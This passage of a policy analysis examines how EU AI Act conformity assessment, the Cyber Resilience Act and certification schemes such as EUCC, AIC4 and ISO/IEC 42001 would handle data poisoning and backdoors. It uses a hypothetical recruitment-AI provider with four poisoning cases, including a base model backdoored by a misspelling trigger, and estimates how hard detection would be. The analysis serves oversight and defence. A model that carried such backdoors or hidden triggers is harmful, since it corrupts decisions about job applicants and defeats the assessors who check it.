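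When AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, its provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures for the German Accreditation Body's research division in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, though the views are their own. They found that many of the procedures don't include a review of the manufacturer's quality management system. For example, a notified body may examine one specimen of a product and leave the manufacturer to check that later units match it.

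The original AI Act gave notified bodies access to datasets and the power to demand tests of embedded AI, but did not require them to assess quality management. The Commission then proposed adding that assessment and removing the access and testing powers. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some products could then pass based on the company's procedures, without anyone testing the AI itself. The text the European Union adopted in July 2026 avoids this problem by keeping the access and testing powers. It also adds an assessment of the quality management system and periodic audits.

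Manufacturers can avoid assessment by a notified body if their product law lets them rely on harmonised standards and they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is impossible while the standards on datasets and cybersecurity are drafts. Once those are final, a product with a trait that the standards overlook could reach the market without an outside check.

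Some products are entirely exempt from the requirements. An embedded system counts as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment, and most custom-made medical devices do not. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this rule exempts even custom-made software for diagnoses where a mistake could kill the patient.

Other product groups may get different rules. The European Union removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law that apply by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to limit the use of Articles 9 to 15. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection, but if the Commission accepted a general cybersecurity rule as equivalent to Article 15, the express duty to address data poisoning might no longer apply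 to those products.

### The evidence an assessor gets

An assessor starts with the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are in Annex IV. For Kandidat, the most relevant items are:

- how it used or modified pre-trained models from other companies;
- where its training data came from, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data;
- its test data, measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and signed test reports;
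- its cybersecurity measures, risk management and monitoring plan.

From these items, an assessor could learn which base model Kandidat downloaded and, if Kandidat described provenance properly, which model wrote the interviews. But the documentation contains only what Kandidat knows. A small company can also provide it in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

*Annex VII*, as published by the European Commission, also gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where this is relevant and necessary for its work (point 4.3). Under point 4.4, the body can demand more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

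Access to the model's weights is harder to get. Point 4.5 allows it only on a reasoned request, after the body has exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. This order suits disputes about missing records but is awkward for backdoors, where the weights may be the only evidence. A body could argue that documentation cannot settle whether a downloaded model has a trigger.

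If the training data breaks the Act's rules, point 4.6 requires the provider to retrain the system, not just correct the data, before applying again. The body must explain what was wrong with the data. The retraining requirement covers only a failure "relating to the data used to train" the system, and a backdoor in the base model more clearly violates the cybersecurity requirement than the data requirement. The body would still have to refuse the certificate, but fine-tuning the same base model again might not remove the backdoor.

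No outsider has these powers over Kandidat before it is sold. After that, a market surveillance authority can demand its documentation and datasets and, under stricter conditions, its source code.

### What an assessor could find at Kandidat

Suppose a notified body assessed Kandidat anyway. In the first case, the documentation would show that Kandidat scraped career-advice sites, and the dataset would contain the planted pages. An assessor who read a sample would probably miss them. A better test would take pairs of CVs that differ only in one certificate and see which CV the system prefers. Detecting a 55% preference reliably takes 784 pairs for each certificate, so the body would need 392,000 comparisons to check 500 certificates.

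At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 25 harmless certificates would look suspicious. Retesting those on new CVs would leave about one. But if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of this size, the chance of detecting it in both is only 64%. The body could raise that figure by testing more pairs. It would also have to decide whether a preference found in both rounds was unjustified, since some certificates indicate useful skills.

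The second case is much harder. The documentation would name the base model. A fingerprint check would expose an altered copy, but not a backdoor in the developer's own file.

The assessor could then search for the trigger. A seven-letter word has roughly 400 misspellings with one missing, added, changed or swapped letter, so 10,000 common words would give about 4 million candidates. A trigger that sends a CV to the top might still work among other spelling mistakes, so the assessor could put 100 candidates in each CV and test them all with 40,000 CVs.

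This search is feasible only because the example specifies what kind of trigger to look for. If the trigger could be any sequence of three words from the same vocabulary, there would be a trillion (10,000³) candidates. The assessor would then need methods that examine the model's weights, and those do not find every trigger either.

Provenance records for the synthetic interviews would help the assessor choose what to test. Tests with matched CVs could show the preference for unbroken careers, and training a second system without the interviews would show whether they had caused it. A notified body could ask for both tests under point 4.4. If it ordered retraining, it would also need to check the new interviews, because the same model could pass on the preference again.

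The altered verdicts in the fourth case are the easiest to find if Kandidat has kept change logs and the original verdicts. The assessor should compare a sample of the dataset's verdicts with the recruiters' own records. Access to the current dataset alone would not be enough, and a good accuracy score would not rule out tampering, because the engineer might have changed the test files too.

### What assessment tools ask for

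The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the best evidence of how assessors will work comes from research projects and official catalogues. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) breaks the Act's obligations into 48 smaller requirements and assigns 66 verification activities to them. Only 13 of these activities are tests, including one that checks that data is encrypted. The rest are controls, such as keeping a log.

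Jacobs and colleagues applied their scheme to one system, an AI tool that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. This was not a formal conformity assessment, and they note that the AI Act does not currently provide one for AI in vehicles. They tested the tool with simulated attacks and heavy network traffic. Their plan also includes records that link the original network data to each trained model, which would be useful after an insider attack.

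The published results include no poisoning test, search for backdoors or check on what generated any synthetic data. Some entries describe completed work, but others are instructions, such as one to monitor changes in network traffic, so it is hard to tell how much of the scheme the team carried out.

The recruitment toolkit by Punzi and colleagues asks more directly about poisoning. It has 94 checklist items and 488 questions, which the researchers developed with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions on Article 15 ask how a provider:

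- spots unusual patterns that could indicate poisoning;
- checks the integrity of pre-trained components;
- authenticates and records model updates to prevent the "silent insertion of malicious weights";
- preserves logs and data for investigation after an attack.

Another question is about tampering by "authorized or unauthorized personnel", so it covers insiders more clearly than Article 15(5) does. But it concerns new data for systems that keep learning after release, so it would not cover the engineer's changes to Kandidat's original files.

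The toolkit's questions do not guarantee adequate tests. Kandidat could answer the question about pre-trained components by citing its fingerprint check alone. None of the Article 15 questions specifically covers searching for triggers or naming the model that wrote synthetic data. The toolkit's published example deals with one function, scoring candidates, and suggests evidence a provider might collect. Punzi and colleagues did not assess a real system and list testing the toolkit in real recruitment settings as future work.

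Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a catalogue called QUAIDAL that translates the AI Act's terms for data quality into specific measures and metrics, according to *BSI* (2025), a notice from the industry association Silicon Saxony. heise online's *Data quality* reports that the BSI wants training data to be correct, complete and resistant to manipulation, and wants developers to address this from the moment they collect the data. This is sensible advice for dealing with planted web pages and altered verdicts, but a data catalogue is less useful for a downloaded model whose training data the provider has never seen.

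The BSI has also published a test catalogue for AI in finance. It has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security, data quality and suitable testing methods, according to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine. Assessors can work from both catalogues, but neither provides evidence of how many real systems would pass.

### Can good procedures stand in for tests?

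Assessors have good reason to spend much of an assessment on a company's procedures. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of an AI system is inconclusive, because the system may change as it learns or respond unpredictably to untested inputs. How the company deals with unexpected behaviour is therefore important evidence. Procedures also cover what a behavioural test cannot show, such as who could edit the recruiters' verdicts. An assessor can check access controls and change logs in days, whereas a search for every possible backdoor would never end.

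But procedures do not establish how a model behaves, so an assessor could find a company well run even though its product is faulty. Kandidat could keep a perfect record of downloading a backdoored model from its original developer. It could also document exactly which model wrote its interviews and clean every file, yet still pass on the preference for unbroken careers.

Jacobs and colleagues want assessors to examine both the organisation and the system. Internal control includes the provider's own test results as well as paperwork. Its weakness is that Kandidat chooses the tests and judges the results. Requiring Kandidat to run a few behavioural tests chosen by an outsider would make it harder to pass by testing only what already works.

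### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

Notified bodies may not be ready in time. The EU cited delays in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment when explaining why it was postponing the high-risk rules. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, October 2025).

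Team-NB later warned that it might not be possible to designate the bodies until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess the devices before the rules apply to those devices in August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and differences between countries, and argues that late standards will make each assessment more complicated.

The 2026 amendments are meant to speed this up. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that assess products under other EU laws can also assess the AI in those products, if the authorities have already checked certain aspects of the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that works under several product laws will have to apply only once.

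New codes will show which types of AI each body may assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. This should prevent a body that specialises in medical images from assessing a language model without the right expertise. But a body short of time and staff is still more likely to review a provider's test reports than to retrain a model or search it for triggers. Point 4.4 requires the body to run its own tests only if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory.

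Kandidat does not need a notified body, so a shortage of them would not delay its product. But a shortage would make the Commission less likely to require outside assessments for recruitment tools.

### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. This could reveal effects that are too small to notice in any one decision. Suppose 8% of applicants have had a career break, and the system gives 18% of them an interview, compared with 20% of everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Kandidat needs data on about

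n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 11.5) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

applicants with a career break. The number 11.5 is the ratio of other applicants to those with a break. Kandidat would therefore need about 40,000 applicants in total. If 100,000 people a year apply through its system, that takes less than five months. An employer with 2,000 applicants a year would need 20 years, so Kandidat would have to combine data from many employers.

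A difference in interview rates would give Kandidat a reason to run the test with matched CVs, but it would not prove the system was at fault, because the two groups might differ in other ways. Kandidat would see the difference only if its monitoring plan recorded career breaks.

The Commission must publish guidance on these monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to recruitment tools. It originally had to adopt a binding template, but the amendments made it voluntary. Providers can therefore adapt their monitoring to their products, but they can also leave out an inconvenient comparison.

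Monitoring is less likely to catch the backdoor, which might affect only one CV a year. A recruiter could notice that a very weak application had been ranked at the top and report it. Kandidat could then search that CV for the misspelling that triggers the backdoor, if the employer had kept the CV. Employers must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a log of scores without the CVs might not contain the misspelling.

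Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so indirect sex discrimination caused by the synthetic interviews could qualify. A preference for a worthless certificate probably would not qualify, even if it kept many people from getting an interview. A backdoor that Kandidat found before anyone had used it probably would not qualify either.

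The reporting duty helps investigators once somebody has discovered a problem. Until it informs the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If Kandidat immediately retrained its system and deleted the old version, it could destroy the best evidence of a backdoor. In their toolkit, Punzi and colleagues therefore ask providers how they show that they have preserved datasets and copies of the model unaltered.

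Kandidat would report to a national authority, while a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office. National authorities must pass incident reports on to the Commission, which could notice that several faulty recruitment tools share a base model, but only if the reports identify that model.

Rejected applicants can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, and can start an investigation by complaining to a market surveillance authority. National equality bodies can obtain Kandidat's documentation through that authority and, if it is insufficient, ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The test could be the first time anyone outside Kandidat compares matched CVs, but that comparison would depend on somebody already suspecting that career breaks were the problem.

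## Cybersecurity certification and the Cyber Resilience Act

In its own assessment, Kandidat has to show that its system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. It can do this from scratch, or it can rely on a document it already has under another EU law. Article 42 allows this for cybersecurity certificates and Cyber Resilience Act declarations. This spares companies from proving the same thing twice, which makes sense for passwords and encryption but less sense for poisoning, unless someone has checked for poisoning under the other law.

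### The two routes in Article 42

Under Article 42(2), authorities presume that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or a statement of conformity from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the document covers. If Kandidat's certificate covered access control but not poisoning, Kandidat would still have to prove separately that it had dealt with poisoning. An outside body or authority issues a certificate, but manufacturers issue their own statements of conformity, which the Cybersecurity Act allows only at "basic", the lowest of three assurance levels.

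The July 2026 amendments, officially the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under this provision, high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. According to a recital, the rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the legislators repeated it to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

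"Deemed" sounds stronger than "presumed", because an authority can normally rebut a presumption with evidence. The difference may be small in practice, since an authority can still argue that the system never met the conditions.

Under Article 42(1), if a provider trains and tests its system on data that reflects the setting where customers will use it, authorities presume that the data meets Article 10(4). Kandidat could benefit by using German CVs for a German product. But the presumption does not cover errors, bias or cybersecurity, so it would not help Kandidat if an engineer had altered the verdicts on those CVs.

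### What the declaration must show

Article 12(1) of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets three conditions:

- the product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I, which concern its security properties;
- the manufacturer's processes meet Part II, which concerns the handling of vulnerabilities;
- the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates "the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act.

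The third condition matters most for poisoning, because Article 15 requires measures against poisoning where appropriate. But a declaration of conformity is a short formal document. Under Annex V, it identifies the product and manufacturer, states that the product complies with the relevant laws, and lists any standards, certificates and notified body involved. It has no field for Article 15, only a general one for additional information. Kandidat could state there that its system has the required protection, but could hardly demonstrate it.

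A careful manufacturer would cite its risk assessment and test reports in the declaration. Once the cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 is final, the manufacturer could cite that too, which would be more convincing because the standard deals directly with poisoning.

The declaration does not affect the rest of the AI Act. Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act expressly preserves the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, and Articles 9 and 10 of that Act continue to apply. If Kandidat's system marked down parents returning to work, Kandidat could not rely on the declaration as a defence under any of those AI Act provisions.

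### Which version of Kandidat's product could use this route

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, so it would cover a program that employers install on their own computers. It also covers a manufacturer's "remote data processing" if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. If the installed program sent CVs to Kandidat's server for ranking, the Act would cover the server too.

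A service that employers open in a browser, with nothing to install, would probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Its recitals refer such cloud services to the NIS2 Directive, which concerns the security of organisations. Many recruitment tools work this way, and their providers could not use Article 42(3).

It is less clear whether the Act covers the servers where Kandidat trains its model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, reports that remote data processing does not include a manufacturer's internal systems, such as HR systems and the pipelines that build and release software. A training pipeline seems very similar to those pipelines. If it is also excluded, the product requirements would not apply directly where most poisoning happens.

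The training stage still matters under the Act because a manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks and take the results into account during design, development and production. It must also report severe incidents, which can include an attack on its development process that increases the risk to users or other people.

The developer of Kandidat's base model may have no duties under the Act. Free and open-source software counts as being on the market only if its maker earns money from it, and the same would presumably apply to an open-weight model that qualifies as such software. Kandidat would be responsible for the finished product, and the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free ones. That duty helps in the second case, although a developer's good reputation and a matching file fingerprint might satisfy it.

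### Does Annex I cover poisoning?

Annex I does not mention training data, poisoning or AI models. Its closest requirement is that products protect the integrity of "stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data", commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user".

This requirement refers to the user, which suggests that it covers products in operation. It would clearly apply if an intruder replaced the model's weights on an employer's computer. It applies less clearly to the certificate seller's pages, because they shaped the weights before the product had any users, and the product runs exactly as Kandidat delivered it.

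Annex I also requires manufacturers to sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", which applies better to backdoors. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A misspelling that sends any CV to the top of the list surely qualifies. But Kandidat does not know about the backdoor, so it would not violate this requirement by selling the system. Part II does require "effective and regular tests", so Kandidat could not skip testing, but it does not require a test for hidden triggers.

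| Question | Article 15(5) of the AI Act | Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated training data | Named | Not named; possibly part of the risk assessment |
| Tampered pre-trained components | Named | Covered as a vulnerability once known |
| Changes to the product after delivery | Covered by the general rule on attacks | Covered in detail, including programs and configuration |
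| Updates and disclosure after a flaw is found | "Respond" and "resolve", without details | Covered in detail |
| Unwanted behaviour with no attacker | Probably not | Probably not |

The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful once somebody has found a backdoor. Kandidat would have to fix it without delay, normally send employers a free security update, and then publish information about the flaw. For a backdoor in the weights, the update would probably be a retrained or replaced model. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life.

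Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. If Kandidat's list named its base model and exact version, Kandidat could quickly tell whether a newly discovered backdoor affected its product. The list only has to cover "top-level dependencies", so it can omit the datasets and models used to build the base model. Manufacturers do not have to give the list to customers, but a market surveillance authority can request it.

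Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for recruitment tools. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to products already on the market. If Kandidat had reliable evidence that an applicant had exploited the misspelling, it would have to warn ENISA and a national cybersecurity response team within 24 hours. It would not have to report a backdoor that a researcher found in good faith before anyone exploited it.

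### Could poisoning drop out in practice?

The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act are clearer than Annex I about data poisoning. Under recital 51, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's "use, behaviour or performance", such as data poisoning, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act has almost the same wording, as the European Commission's *Recital 77* page shows.

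There is a strong legal argument that a manufacturer must deal with poisoning to benefit from Article 42(3), because otherwise the declaration could not demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. The legislators also stated in 2026 that they did not intend to change how the laws interact, so it would be odd to read Article 42(3) as a way around Article 15(5). On this reading, the rule saves Kandidat some paperwork but does not reduce the protection it needs.

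The opposing argument concerns practice more than law. A manufacturer will naturally work through the list in Annex I, and neither that list nor the declaration form mentions poisoning. The recitals are not binding, and a manufacturer may conclude in its risk assessment that a requirement does not apply to its product. It could complete the list, add a sentence about Article 15 and believe that it had finished.

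An outsider would probably not correct this before the sale. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally replaces the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, so Kandidat assesses itself under both laws. An exception covers some products that are important for security, such as firewalls and intrusion detection systems, but not recruitment software. If a covered product is also a high-risk AI system and would otherwise need only internal control, the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure applies to its cybersecurity.

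The strict reading is better, since the loose reading makes the third condition almost meaningless. But an authority would have to check the technical documentation to find out which reading a company had followed.

Guidance could settle this. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*, reported that the Commission planned guidance on the two laws and had set up a group to work on it. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) shows that in April the Commission still described such guidance as something it might issue. The Commission published its general, non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, according to Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

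The standards are at an early stage too. The first one supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It contains general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its life. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and those for particular products will add detailed requirements. The Commission's examples include routers, door locks, browsers and password managers, but no AI systems. Providers will probably have to rely on prEN 18282 for anything specific to poisoning.

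### Product certificates under EUCC

EUCC, the first EU scheme adopted under the Cybersecurity Act, certifies products such as chips, smartcards and network equipment. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that defines the product, the threats it must resist and the security functions that the manufacturer claims for it. A laboratory then checks the design, tests the functions and searches for vulnerabilities. EUCC offers only the "substantial" and "high" assurance levels, so manufacturers cannot certify their own products.

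Suppose Kandidat applied for a certificate. Its security target might state that only authorised staff can see CVs and that the program will not start if someone has changed the weights. The laboratory could confirm both claims even if the weights had contained a backdoor from the beginning, so an accurate certificate would give an employer no reason to trust the rankings.

In principle, the evaluation could cover a trained model's behaviour. The Common Criteria allow manufacturers to define requirements outside the standard catalogue, so Kandidat's evaluation could include the claim that no hidden trigger changes an applicant's rank. The laboratory could not verify such a broad claim. A narrower one would be more realistic, for example that replacing any single word in a CV with a common misspelling does not move the CV more than a few places in the ranking.

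The parts of the Common Criteria on the manufacturer's working methods could be more useful. At stricter levels, evaluators examine how the manufacturer controls changes and protects its development environment. If Kandidat included its training files in these controls, evaluators could check who was able to alter the recruiters' verdicts. This would be voluntary, because the evaluation method was designed for source code and hardware.

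A certificate applies to a particular version of a system. An EUCC certificate can last up to five years, and a company that fine-tuned its system every month would produce 60 versions in that time. Re-evaluating each one would be very expensive. If the company treated retraining as a minor change instead, the certificate could remain valid after the company had replaced the model that the laboratory tested.

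The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission require European certificates for critical products. The current list contains smartcards, smart meter gateways and hardware with secure enclosures. Kandidat's system is not on the list and does not resemble anything on it.

### Cloud certificates and certification of AI

The planned cloud scheme, EUCS, would cover services rather than products. An assessor would examine how a provider runs its service, including staff access, encryption, data centre security and incident response. ENISA published a draft in December 2020, but the scheme then stalled, largely because governments disagreed about whether its highest level should require protection from non-European laws.

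If Kandidat rented servers from a certified provider, the certificate would be good evidence that strangers could not easily get into its training files. It would not cover what Kandidat chose to store or train on those servers. Kandidat might also seek a certificate for its own browser-based service, but that certificate would still cover how the service is run, and not normally a hidden preference in the model.

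ENISA has studied AI security for several years, but the EU has no certification scheme designed for AI systems. ENISA's 2023 report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* found that general security standards can reduce many risks to AI, but that there are gaps in methods for testing machine learning and for tracing data and AI components through their life cycle. These gaps would hinder any future scheme, because certification needs tests that give similar results in different laboratories. Behavioural tests with matched CVs come close to meeting that requirement, but searches for unknown triggers do not.

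New schemes may arrive faster under the revised Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed on 20 January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*, the proposal would simplify certification and set a default period of 12 months for developing a scheme. EUCC took about four and a half years from the Commission's request to adoption. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve the proposal. Even if they do, a deadline would not solve the testing problem, and it could encourage a scheme that covers only what is easy to test.

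### AIC4 and ISO/IEC 42001

Two documents outside the EU's system are more relevant to AI, but neither creates a presumption under Article 42. In 2021, Germany's BSI published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services that builds on C5, its general catalogue for cloud security. An independent auditor examines the service and reports on its controls, either on a single date or as they worked over a period.

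AIC4 covers the training process and the model as well as the servers. Its security criteria include testing the robustness of the trained model and of the learning pipeline, where poisoning occurs. Other criteria cover the traceability and credibility of data sources, data quality and bias. If Kandidat offered a cloud service, an AIC4 auditor would have good reason to ask where the career advice came from and how Kandidat had tested for poisoning. However, the auditor mainly judges the provider's own tests, so a backdoor those tests missed would probably remain hidden. The catalogue also predates the research on trait transfer.

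ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification bodies audit the organisation's policies, risk assessments and responsibilities. The standard includes controls on data quality, data provenance and suppliers, but an organisation can leave out controls if it justifies doing so. A certificate would be some evidence that Kandidat keeps records of its synthetic interviews and checks its suppliers, but not that anyone had tested the rankings, because the audit covers the management system rather than a product.

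| Document | What the assessor examines | Could it cover a model's behaviour? | Effect on Article 15's cybersecurity requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act declaration | Usually the manufacturer's assessment of its own product | Yes, because it must address Article 15, but with no set test | Deemed compliance if all conditions are met |
| EUCC certificate | One version of a product and the security claims about it | Only if the manufacturer claims it and a laboratory can test it | Presumption for what it covers |
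| EUCS certificate (planned) | The running of a cloud service | Unlikely | Presumption for what it covers, if the EU adopts the scheme |
| AIC4 report | An AI cloud service, including its data and tests | Partly | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management of AI | Only through its procedures | None |

The documents with legal effect are therefore less specific to AI than AIC4, which has no legal effect. Kandidat could still use an AIC4 report as evidence in its technical documentation, but it would itself have to show how the report relates to Article 15.

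### The Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, is mostly about advanced AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in other software. It also names data poisoning and model poisoning and, without adding a new requirement, calls on organisations to assess and reduce these risks "in line with relevant provisions of the AI Act".

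The plan includes an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which the Commission intends to support from 2027. It could eventually develop better tests for backdoors, but the Commission wants it to concentrate on systemic risks from general-purpose models. According to a footnote, it will not be a conformity assessment body, so Kandidat could not get a certificate from it.

ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also due to set up a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Organisations will use it to test how well AI performs cybersecurity tasks such as vulnerability scanning, not whether a model complies with the AI Act. ENISA will also publish guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security operations. Uuk reported that the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on the plan on 16 November. None of the key actions on evaluating AI or preparing organisations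 for attacks would create a certification scheme for AI systems.

### The four cases

The legal answer for the planted career-advice pages depends on which reading of Article 12(1) is right. An EUCC or EUCS certificate would probably not cover the pages, because they were collected in the normal way, without anyone breaking into a system. The problem would be most likely to come up in an AIC4 audit, because AIC4 has criteria on data sources.

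The Cyber Resilience Act helps most with the backdoored base model, but mainly after someone discovers the backdoor. That still depends on Kandidat's tests detecting it or on someone else finding the trigger.

Nearly all of these documents deal only with attacks and weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so they do not cover the preference in the synthetic interviews. Kandidat could hold a valid declaration and an EUCC certificate while its system marked down parents returning to work. An AIC4 auditor might find the preference under the criteria on bias, if Kandidat or the auditor thought to compare applicants with and without career breaks.

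Certification is better suited to the altered verdicts, because auditors routinely check access rights and change logs. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an AIC4 audit or a broad EUCC evaluation could show that one engineer was able to edit the files without a second person's approval. A certificate for the cloud provider would not help, because the engineer had permission to log in. Certification would also not help against an AI agent with permission to edit the files, unless Kandidat had included the agent's access in the audit.
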